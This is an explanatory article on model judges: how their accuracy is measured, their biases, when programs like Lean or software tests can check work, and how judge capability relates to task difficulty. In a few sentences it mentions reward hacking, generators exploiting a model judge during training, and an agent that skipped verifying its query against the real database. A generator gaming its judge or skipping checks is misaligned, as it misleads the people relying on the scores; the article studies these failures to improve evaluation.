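# When a Model Judge Can Be Trusted: Checkable Tasks, Hard Judgements and Human Review

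## What a model judge does and how its reliability is measured

A model judge is a language model asked to grade, rank, accept or reject a piece of work, usually one produced by another language model, the generator. Model judges offer an alternative to two older ways of grading. In their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) explain that human graders are slow and expensive, and that automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, often miss fluency, logical coherence and creativity.

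The practice took off when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons between chatbot answers, about as often as people agreed with each other. That finding explains why judges spread, but it is a poor guide to how well a current judge handles harder work.

### One task, graded three ways

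Suppose the task is to turn a notice into a one-sentence text message. The notice announces that the pool closes at 5 pm on Friday for repairs and reopens at 9 am on Monday. The generator writes two drafts:

- Draft A: "The pool is closed from 5 pm Friday to 9 am Monday."
- Draft B: "The pool is closed for repairs from 5 pm Friday and reopens at 8 am Monday."

In a single verdict, the judge sees one draft and either accepts it, rejects it or gives it a mark. A good judge accepts draft A, which gets the facts right but leaves out the reason, and rejects draft B, which sends swimmers to a locked door.

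In a pairwise choice, the judge sees both drafts and picks the better one or declares a tie. Draft A should win, but B would also win against a draft with two wrong times, so a win alone does not show that a draft is fit to send.

For a rubric score, the judge answers a list of yes/no questions and a formula combines the answers. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), which scores tasks that no program can check, uses a weighted average, dividing the total weight of the criteria the work meets by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose the closing time and the reopening time carry weight 3 each, and the reason and the one-sentence limit carry weight 1 each. Draft A scores 7/8, or 0.875. Draft B misses one of the two times and scores 5/8, or 0.625, which makes it look middling rather than harmful. Whoever writes the rubric has to decide whether one fault should be enough to give a draft a very low score.

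The two formats can give conflicting results. Li and colleagues point out that a draft with a mark of 5 can lose head to head against a draft with a mark of 4, and that a judge may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Pairwise choices seem to be more stable for comparing models. When *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used judges to predict the performance of 16 models, swapping one strong judge for another changed the squared error by a median of 0.30, while the gap between pairwise judging and absolute scoring was 0.78. The drawback of pairwise judging is that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates.

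Single marks can also produce ties. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary judges gave two attempts the same mark 27% of the time on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Its remedy is to average all the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of keeping only the most likely one. With 20 possible marks, the judge picked the successful attempt out of a pair 77.5% of the time, up from 73.1% on the coarsest scale.

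### Uses

Benchmarks were the first use of model judges. MT-Bench consists of 80 open-ended, two-turn questions. Nobody could write a program to mark the answers, so a model judge marks them in place of people.

A judge can also choose which of a generator's several attempts at a task to keep. Kwok and colleagues reached an 86.5% success rate on Terminal-Bench V2 this way. A perfect selector choosing among the attempts of every system on the benchmark's leaderboard would have reached 98.9%.

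In training, the judge's score becomes the reward that the generator learns to increase. *Autorubric* (2026) used a Gemini model as the judge, at a total cost of about $12, and raised the generator's average rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795. A small judge can also be enough to raise the score. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge raised a generator's score on a science rubric from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, which needed 10.7 times as much judging time, the generator reached 0.594. But both papers' gains are in rubric scores, which are only as reliable as the judge that produces them. Training also rewards the generator for finding the judge's mistakes, which a benchmark only averages over. This can lead to reward hacking, where a model scores well on a check without doing what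 the check was meant to measure.

Finally, judges review the work of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out many steps. *AgentJudgeBench* tests judges on 3,808 of these workflows. On the hard ones, every judge levelled off at 77–82% accuracy when it wasn't given the right answer.

Using a model judge costs money. In a file-conversion test reported by *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), the judge calls cost more than twice as much as the conversion itself.

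### Counting a judge's errors

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it with rules of thumb. Measuring a judge properly requires trusted labels, which are verdicts that the tester takes as correct. These come either from qualified people or from a crisp check, a test whose result does not depend on anyone's opinion.

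The way people make the labels affects a judge's measured accuracy. For *SciGen-Verifier* (2026), a paper on checking scientific images, three experts independently labelled 300 items, and only items with unanimous labels counted. This rule makes the labels more reliable but also excludes the cases that experts found hard, so the judges' measured accuracy is probably too high.

Given trusted labels, a few quantities do most of the work:

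- Acceptance rate for correct work (the true positive rate, TPR) = correct items accepted ÷ all correct items
- Error detection rate (the true negative rate, TNR) = faulty items rejected ÷ all faulty items
- Balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) ÷ 2
- Raw agreement = (correct items accepted + faulty items rejected) ÷ all items
- Cohen's kappa (κ) = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

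Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each gave each verdict at its usual rate but ignored the work. For accept/reject verdicts, it equals (share the judge accepts × share that is correct) + (share the judge rejects × share that is faulty). Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

In this example, three judges each assess the same 100 items, of which 90 are correct. The first accepts everything. The second rejects one item in ten at random, so its row gives the expected counts. The third looks for faults but makes some mistakes.

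| Judge | Correct items accepted (of 90) | Faulty items rejected (of 10) | Raw agreement | Balanced accuracy | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Rejects by lot | 81 | 1 | 82% | 50% | 0 |
| Looks for faults | 81 | 8 | 89% | 85% | 0.53 |

The judge that accepts everything has the highest raw agreement, but it is useless because it falsely accepts all ten faulty items. Its chance agreement is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, so κ = (0.9 − 0.9) ÷ 0.1 = 0.

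Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write raw agreement as b × TPR + (1 − b) × TNR, where b is the share of correct work, TPR is the rate at which the judge accepts correct work, and TNR is the rate at which it detects errors. At b = 0.9, TPR counts nine times as much as TNR. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that the models of that time tended to accept answers when in doubt, and caught completely wrong answers more readily than partly wrong ones. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) does better by reporting separately how often each candidate judge passes a wrong proof step.

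The measured error detection rate can also mislead when the test set contains few faulty items. If a judge catches eight of ten faults, its measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could lie between about 49% and 94% (a 95% interval). A test set therefore needs many faulty items, however large it is overall.

Researchers disagree about which single measure to use when choosing between judges. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues against kappa because it depends on the mix of items. If the fault-finding judge in the table kept the same two rates on a set that was half correct and half faulty, its κ would be 0.70 instead of 0.53, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 85%. The paper also describes two real judges that screened 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. The first caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses, while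 the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The first judge has lower plain accuracy than the second (85% against 90%) but higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

Their preference has a mathematical reason. If a judge has the same TPR and TNR for two generators, the difference it reports between their pass rates is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is TPR + TNR − 1. The fault-finding judge has a J of 0.7, so it reports a true gap of ten points as seven. The judge that accepts everything has a J of zero, so it reports no gap.

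Balanced accuracy suits comparisons between generators, but it is less suited to other uses because it treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. Someone who ships whatever the judge passes may care far more about false accepts, and should then look at the error detection rate first and treat rejected good work as a drawback.

The two rates can also differ from one generator to the next. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with 90% raw agreement can overstate or understate a generator's score by ten points. If the judge overstates one generator's score and understates another's, it is guaranteed to rank them correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points. Human labels can correct this bias, but they cost money to collect.

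### A test of 21 judges

The largest study of these measures, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026), ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgements. The benchmarks were MT-Bench, which has human preferences between answers; JudgeBench, which has labels for objective correctness; and RewardBench, which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

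On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.511. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Chance explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. If the three verdicts (A, B or tie) were equally common, guessing would agree a third of the time, and 84.9% agreement would give a κ of about 0.77. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out the items that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. In the 2023 results on the same benchmark, GPT-4's agreement with people similarly fell from 85% to 66% once ties counted. Chance agreement and the exclusion of ties both make raw agreement look better than it should.

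Kappa (κ) doesn't measure a judge's reliability when every trusted label is the same. Norman and colleagues ran into this problem with RewardBench, whose standard software puts every preferred answer first, so the trusted label is always "A" and κ is 0 for every judge. After they shuffled the order of the answers, κ ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

The rankings also differed between the two benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Some of this change is noise, because all 21 judges score within a narrow range on MT-Bench (κ from 0.376 to 0.511). On JudgeBench the range is 0.271 to 0.875, and those differences are too large to dismiss. A judge that is good at predicting which chatbot answer people will like may be much worse at identifying which answer is correct.

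The third result shows that repeating a test cannot reveal a bias that affects every run in the same way. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time it saw the same items, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But when it saw each pair in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, where an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder position bias.

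To keep the judges comparable, the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning before the verdict where they could. Judges that reason first might do better than these figures show.

An audit by Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, also found bias. Stronger judges were less sensitive to the order of the two answers, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. Polling the same judge several times hardly helped. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, because its votes shared the same errors. One judge in *Beyond Leaderboards* reversed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, therefore propose first testing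 whether scores stay consistent when the judge's instructions contain typos, line breaks or synonyms, and only then comparing the judge with people.

Agreement among model judges is no substitute for comparing their scores with human ones. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) studied legal reasoning about human rights cases and found that three model judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did. On how comprehensive the reasoning was, agreement corrected for chance was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the annotators. The judges' scores correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33. But annotators who agree this little are an unreliable standard, so part of the mismatch may come from their labels rather than from the judges.

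### Three readings of one claim

The rule of thumb that a judge's capability must match the task can mean three different things, each of which predicts different failures.

On one view, a judge must be able to do the task itself. Otherwise it has no independent way to determine the right answer, so it should fail as a judge wherever it would fail as a generator. Even if that is true, being able to do the task may not be enough. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded an elementary maths problem it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it.

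The second reading is that the judge must be at least as strong as the model whose work it grades. If so, a fixed judge should get worse as the models it grades improve, even on the same tasks. Research on supervising strong models with weaker ones, such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), works from the hypothesis that this decline is avoidable.

Under the third reading, the judge needs much less ability, only enough to detect the particular error in front of it. Kwok and colleagues describe two attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. In one, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the outputs. In the other, it built a new database and never checked its query against the real one. Gemini 2.5 Flash spotted the omission, though it described the fault in hedged terms. A judge can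 see that a check is missing by reading the log carefully, without being able to write the faster query. If this reading is right, a judge's error detection rate should depend more on the kind of fault than on the difficulty of the task, and the same judge could catch every skipped test while missing a subtle flaw in the query.

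## Deciding whether success can be checked crisply

Some tasks are so much easier to check than to do that a short program can replace a model judge. Anyone planning to use a model judge should therefore first ask which parts of the task a program could check. A program can rarely check all of a task, even in mathematics and software, where crisp checks are strongest.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

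Factoring is a textbook example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Finding the two primes that multiply to 263,467 means trying one candidate after another, but anyone given 487 and 541 can check them by multiplying.

Language models show the same gap. Davis, Hanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Networks of Networks* that GPT-4o could factor a product of two three-digit primes only 3.7% of the time. When the same model judged proposed factorisations, it accepted 97% of the correct ones and rejected 90% of the wrong ones.

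The researchers then let GPT-4o make ten attempts at each number and judge them one by one, returning the first attempt it accepted. They report a success rate of 36.6%, which seems too high. If the attempts are independent, at least one of the ten is correct about 31% of the time (1 − 0.963¹⁰), and even a perfect judge couldn't beat that. The paper's own formula gives a lower figure still. If r is the chance that one attempt is correct, the judge accepts an attempt with probability

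a = r × TPR + (1 − r) × (1 − TNR)

and, ignoring the cases where it rejects everything, K attempts produce a correct answer with probability

r × TPR × (1 − (1 − a)ᴷ) ÷ a

Here a is about 0.13, and ten attempts should succeed about 21% of the time. More attempts would hardly help, because the formula levels off at 27%. Out of 100 attempts, about 4 are correct and 96 wrong, so a judge that passes a tenth of the wrong ones accepts about 10 wrong answers and only about 4 right ones.

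A program that multiplies the two numbers makes no such mistakes and would get the full 31%. So a crisp check is worth having even for tasks a model can check easily.

In other tasks the judge has no advantage. Davis and colleagues also had models guess a randomly chosen number, and a judge who saw the guesses could do no better than pick one blindly. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, adding a judge to three GPT-4 Turbo attempts raised accuracy by almost 9 points in abstract algebra and formal logic, but changed the scores in geography and world religions by less than half a point. GPT-4 Turbo already answered 93% of the geography questions, which left little to gain, but college chemistry started at 66% and gained only 0.3 points. The researchers argue that these subjects depend on recalling facts, so a judge has no calculation to retrace.

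A model's recall of a fact can be partial, though. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it. After further training on a changed answer, they gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers when judging. A judge that checks facts from memory may therefore pass outdated claims, so it is safer to look them up in a current source.

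### What makes a task easy to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists five properties of tasks that are easy to verify:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
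5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei wanted to predict what AI will learn to do. Under the "verifier's law" of the title, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model on it. For someone choosing a check, objective truth and low noise matter most, because they determine whether a verdict is meaningful. Speed and scale determine how long checking takes and how many answers can be checked. The fifth property matters when picking the best of several attempts, but much less when deciding whether to accept one.

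A sudoku has the first four properties. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. At the other extreme, proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes marking a competition problem trivial, and a good set of tests shows whether a program works without anyone having to read it line by line. But somebody still has to write the key or the tests, and any mistake in them affects every verdict that follows.

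A quick check can also cover less than it seems to. Wei gives the example that a team of engineers needs years to build a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that photos load, but would not notice leaked passwords or a server that fails under heavy traffic.

### When there are many acceptable answers

If a question has only one right answer, anyone who can answer it can grade a response by working out the answer and comparing the two. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, point out that this method fails when there are many right answers. A response may then differ from the judge's own answer and be just as good.

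Producing an answer, meanwhile, gets easier. Chandak and colleagues compare it to throwing a dart at a board. A bigger board is easier to hit, but tracing its exact edge may be no easier. If half of all possible answers are acceptable, a random guesser needs two tries on average to find one. The paper's example is to produce two graphs (networks of points and lines) with different structures, which can be done by giving one of them an extra line. Checking someone else's pair is much harder if both graphs have the same number of points and lines, because the checker may have to search through many ways of matching up the points.

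A task with many acceptable answers can still be easy to check if a short rule separates them from the rest. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for example, but the last digit shows whether a number is odd.

The pool notice from the previous section has no such rule, even though a good notice takes only a few seconds to write. A program could require the text message to contain "5 pm" and "9 am". It would reject "shut from 17:00 Friday", which is fine, and accept "The pool opens at 5 pm Friday and closes at 9 am Monday", which swaps the opening and closing times. Someone could add more patterns, but people will always find another way to word the message.

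Chandak and colleagues also found that, on the MMLU-Pro and MATH benchmarks, Qwen models were about as good at verifying answers as at producing them, and the smaller models were worse at verifying. This doesn't rule out an advantage for checking, because the scoring was strict. A model got credit for a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. With ten options, a model that judges each option correctly 95% of the time would get all ten right on only about 60% of questions (0.95¹⁰), assuming its errors are independent.

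### Mathematics: a valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof looks.

*Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026) concludes that researchers should stop testing how well models grade proofs written in ordinary language. One such test, QEDBench, took more than 1,000 hours of expert grading and found that model judges were lenient and gave credit for authoritative-looking formatting. Miranda argues that the only remaining use for a model judge in mathematics is to decide whether the formal theorem is the one its author meant. This is persuasive wherever someone can translate the theorem faithfully into Lean, but Miranda also calls that step the bottleneck.

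*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how a translation can go wrong. The theorem is that every continuous function on a compact set (for example, all numbers from 0 to 1, endpoints included) attains its maximum. Three plausible Lean versions amount to the following:

- Version A: if the set is compact and not empty, it contains a point x where the function is at least as large as at every other point of the set.
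- Version B: the same, without "not empty".
- Version C: for every point y in the set, there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at y.

All three are well-formed, but only version A is faithful. Version B is false because the empty set is compact and has no points. Version C is true of every function, since x can be chosen equal to y.

Lean gives some protection against version B, because nobody can prove a false statement, but none against version C, which has a valid one-line proof. The formal statements most likely to be wrongly accepted are therefore those that are true but nearly trivial.

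This happens in real projects. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about a sequence of random steps from a project on statistical learning. The Lean version assumed both that each step was known beforehand and that its expected value, given what was known, was zero. Only steps that are always zero meet both conditions, so the theorem was valid but practically useless until the developers repaired it. The paper also cites an AI-generated result from OpenAI. The manuscript for that result requires a two-dimensional complex (a shape built from triangles), but the Lean version omits this requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges.

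*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such errors are. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, meaning that they compiled, but only 57.7% both compiled and were judged faithful by two model judges. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. Much of the trouble came from using Lean's error messages as feedback, since a model can change a statement's meaning while editing it to compile. The feedback made many more translations compile, but nearly half of this gain consisted of translations that the judges rejected.

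Newer models make far fewer of these errors. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83% of the statements translated by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those translated by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% for its own single attempts. It rejected 54 of the newer models' translations, but a second review found real errors in only 4 of them, so most of the apparent errors were the judge's own mistakes. That review also relied on models, including Opus 5.5, which had written some of the translations. Lean provided crisp evidence against the judge by proving that nine pairs of translations were equivalent even though the judge had graded them differently.

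This work is still difficult for stronger judges, at least in large projects. Qiu and colleagues collected 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects, 110 of which did not match their informal source. The best judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right on 82.7%. Judging from its counts, it caught 81% of the mismatches and accepted 86% of the faithful statements. When prompted for a structured analysis, it caught 93% of the mismatches but accepted only 54% of the faithful statements. These figures may overstate the judge's accuracy, because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, drafted the labels, and a person reviewed only the cases it was unsure about.

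The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far mechanical checking can go. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof made with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed eight days earlier:

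- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Programs could answer the last three questions. According to *黎曼猜想证明获认证* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was identical to the Riemann hypothesis as already defined in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Several proof checkers from different teams then accepted the proof. People still had to answer the first question, so experts in Lean and number theory reviewed the definition. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared both the statement and the proof correct.

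The reviewers had the advantage of a famous statement that was in the library before the proof existed. But new theorems often rest on new definitions, and an error in any of them can change what the theorem means. Qiu and colleagues mention a project on Brownian motion whose main theorem depends on 227 items. A tool narrowed these down to 14 that people needed to check for meaning, which is manageable and far less work than reading the proof.

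### Software: tests that don't match the request

Software tests run a program and compare what it does with what it should do. Like Lean, they give the same result no matter who runs them, but someone has to decide what to test. For coding benchmarks and training, that decision is often automatic.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a typical pipeline. It takes a developer's change to a GitHub project and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. The problem description becomes the generator's instructions. The pipeline then confirms that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. This shows that the tests respond to the original fix, but a different and equally good fix might fail them.

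The mismatches that Qwen Team found are sometimes absurd:

- The whole instruction was "do-while loop". The tests also required support for two other operators that it never mentioned.
- The instruction referred to comments in a private Slack channel, which the generator could not read.
- The instruction was to stop a physics package from crashing on import when an optional component was missing. The tests checked unrelated plasma calculations, so fixing the import made no difference to the result.
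- The instruction was to write code to delete a dataset. The test expected an output message with a typo in it, and rejected correct code that spelled the message properly.

Qwen Team built a model judge to find such tasks, an agent that could open files, run commands and read the tests. It decided whether the instructions were clear enough to act on and whether the tests matched them. The team compared five set-ups of this judge with human labels using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives that it finds). The scores were about 91 to 95 out of 100 for clarity but only 75 to 81 for the match between instructions and tests.

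Judging the match is harder because the judge must work out from the source code what the tests exercise. Some of the difference could also come from the mix of tasks, because F1, like raw agreement, gives a lenient judge a high score when most items are good. The test set was also small. The published percentages fit a set with 47 positive cases for the match, of which the best set-up would have found 41 and the weakest 36. In the best set-up, the judge also saw the original fix.

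Faulty tests give a misleading measure of what models can do. Qwen Team found that faulty tasks were much more common among those a model never solved, so a task that looks very hard may just have bad instructions or tests. OpenAI found the same problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes that it had released in 2024 as an improvement on an earlier version. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company stopped recommending the benchmark after auditing 27.6% of its tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions.

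OpenAI suggested SWE-Bench Pro instead. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too. As generators improve, they fail fewer sound tasks, so faulty tests account for more of the failures that remain. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern with Lean translations. A check that was good enough for last year's generator may need rechecking even if nobody has changed it.

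Tests can also be too lenient. They may leave out part of the request, and code that passes all of them may still be hard to maintain.

### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

Qwen Team judges a check by three qualities. Scalability is whether the check can run as often as needed. Faithfulness is how fully it captures what the user wanted. Robustness is whether its verdicts stay reliable on unusual inputs and against a generator that is getting better at passing it.

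By Qwen Team's account, most checks have only two of the three:

| Check | Scalability | Faithfulness | Robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software tests | Yes | Covers only a thin layer of the request | Relatively good |
| Model judge | Yes | Yes | A stronger generator can exploit it |
| Human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

Wei's list covers the first two columns fairly well but has no equivalent of robustness. This omission matters most in training, where reward hacking is a danger, and less when someone only wants to check a finished report.

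The table is a rough guide. Its "Yes" for the faithfulness of model judges is generous, given how Qwen Team's own judge did at matching tests to instructions. Lean doesn't fit neatly into any row. It takes little compute to run and is very hard to fool, but its faithfulness depends entirely on the formal statement.

It helps to split a task before choosing how to check it. A program should handle everything that a short rule can settle, which leaves the model judge with a smaller and better-defined question. People should focus on whatever all the other verdicts depend on, such as the formal statement, the answer key or the choice of tests. The following table splits eight tasks this way.

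| Task | What a program can check | What remains a judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factor a number | Whether the factors multiply to it | Nothing |
| Solve a competition problem that has an answer key | Whether the final answer matches | Whether the reasoning is sound |
| Prove a theorem in Lean | Whether every step follows, and from which axioms | Whether the statement and its definitions say what the author meant |
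| Fix a reported bug | Whether the tests pass | Whether the tests match the report, and whether the code will be easy to maintain |
| Build a web page | Whether it loads and its buttons and forms respond | Whether it looks good and is easy to use |
| Turn a notice into a text message | Length, and whether certain times appear | Whether the message is accurate and clear |
| Write a factual essay | Whether quotations match their sources word for word | Whether the sources support the claims, and whether anything important is missing |
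| Choose which product feature to build next | Whether the cost figures add up | Whether customers will want it, and whether something else would be a better use of the money |

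## How capable the judge must be

Someone still has to choose a model judge for whatever a program can't check. The claim that the judge's capability must match the task could mean that the judge must be able to do the task itself, that it must be as strong as the generator, or that it only needs to be able to spot the fault. None of these holds as a strict rule.

### When the judge can't do the task

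In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge must be able to do a task to grade it. They had six models answer 200 questions, 160 on business and finance and 40 from MT-Bench on maths and reasoning. Three analysts with finance degrees then labelled each of the 1,200 responses, using answers written by experts. The researchers dropped the roughly 13% of responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

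Five of the six models also served as judges. Each judge had answered the same questions, so the researchers could split its verdicts by whether its own answer was right. The table gives each judge's agreement with the analysts on single verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not answer | Questions it could not answer, with an expert's reference answer |
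| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five judges were clearly worse at judging answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. Yi 1.5 34B showed no such gap, but it judged poorly even on questions it could answer. When the judges had to pick the correct response from a pair, Yi showed a gap (0.34 against 0.10), while Qwen 2.5 7B did not (0.12 against 0.16).

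Part of the gap could arise because kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong responses. Most of the other models probably also fail the questions GPT-4o gets wrong, so most responses to those questions will be wrong. But this can't explain the whole gap, because giving GPT-4o an expert's reference answer raised its kappa from 0.21 to 0.67 on the same responses.

The reference answer has to be right, but it doesn't have to come from a person. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.69 when the judge was given expert-written references and 0.61 when it was given GPT-4o's own correct answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that had deliberately been made wrong. Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench, 15 were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle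 as 0 instead of 3.

Letting a judge use its own answer as the reference is risky for the same reason. When GPT-4o did this in pairwise choices, its kappa was 0.78 where its answer was right and 0.14 where it was wrong. A small judge with a good reference can beat a bigger judge without one. In single verdicts, Qwen 2.5 7B with expert references agreed with the analysts better than GPT-4o with its own answers (0.63 against 0.52), but in pairwise choices it agreed less well (0.56 against 0.64).

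### Why hard tasks lead judges to reject good work

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked at difficulty more closely in *Variation in Verification*. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters as both generators and judges. The tasks were 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions, all with known answers that the judges didn't see. They counted a problem as hard if few of the 15 models' attempts at it succeeded.

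As problems got harder, the judges' acceptance rate for correct work (TPR) fell steadily. Their error detection rate (TNR) showed no clear trend.

The researchers attribute this to the judge often working out its own answer and comparing it with the one it is given. In one of their problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The two bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks one of the two balls that match in colour. He has six balls to pick from, so the probability is 1/3. A small Qwen model got this right, but GPT-4o, as the judge, worked out 1/5 and rejected the answer.

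A simple model shows why this habit mostly hurts correct work. Suppose a judge always solves the task and accepts only answers that match its own. Let s be the chance that the judge is right, whatever the generator did. Let m be the chance that, when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. Then:

- TPR = s
- TNR = 1 − (1 − s) × m

If harder problems lower s from 0.9 to 0.3 while m stays at 0.2, TPR falls from 0.9 to 0.3, but TNR falls only from 0.98 to 0.86. A judge that gets most problems wrong still rejects most wrong answers, because they usually differ from its own.

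Multiple-choice questions weaken this protection. With three options, a judge that always gets the question wrong rejects every correct answer and accepts about half the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. Zhou and colleagues found judges scoring below 50% on the hardest reasoning questions, and they attribute this to the same effect.

They also compared each judge's balanced accuracy with its own success at solving:

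- On problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40–50% of the time, better solvers were better judges in an almost straight line (a correlation above 0.9).
- On hard problems, solved 10–30% of the time, extra ability hardly helped. Balanced accuracy in maths levelled off at around 65%.
- On easy problems, solved 80–90% of the time, the strongest models had nearly equal success at solving but differed widely as judges.

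The levelling-off on hard problems may not apply to current judges. Those problems were hard for 2024 and early 2025 models, but they are medium or easy for a model that solves most of them today.

### Solving and judging are different skills

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses Olympiad proofs to test stronger judges on harder work. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 29 judges that graded the same steps, GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 87%. GPT-4.1 scored 56%, and its published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only 14% of the faulty ones. Judges that were better at solving hard maths problems tended to rank higher.

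Here, weak judges missed errors instead of rejecting good work, probably because most of these problems have no short final answer to compare. A judge that can't follow a proof finds no specific error in it, so it accepts the proof.

A model that can solve a task may still be poor at judging solutions to it. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 conference paper, found that models were often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks. This held for multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and missed small errors in otherwise correct solutions.

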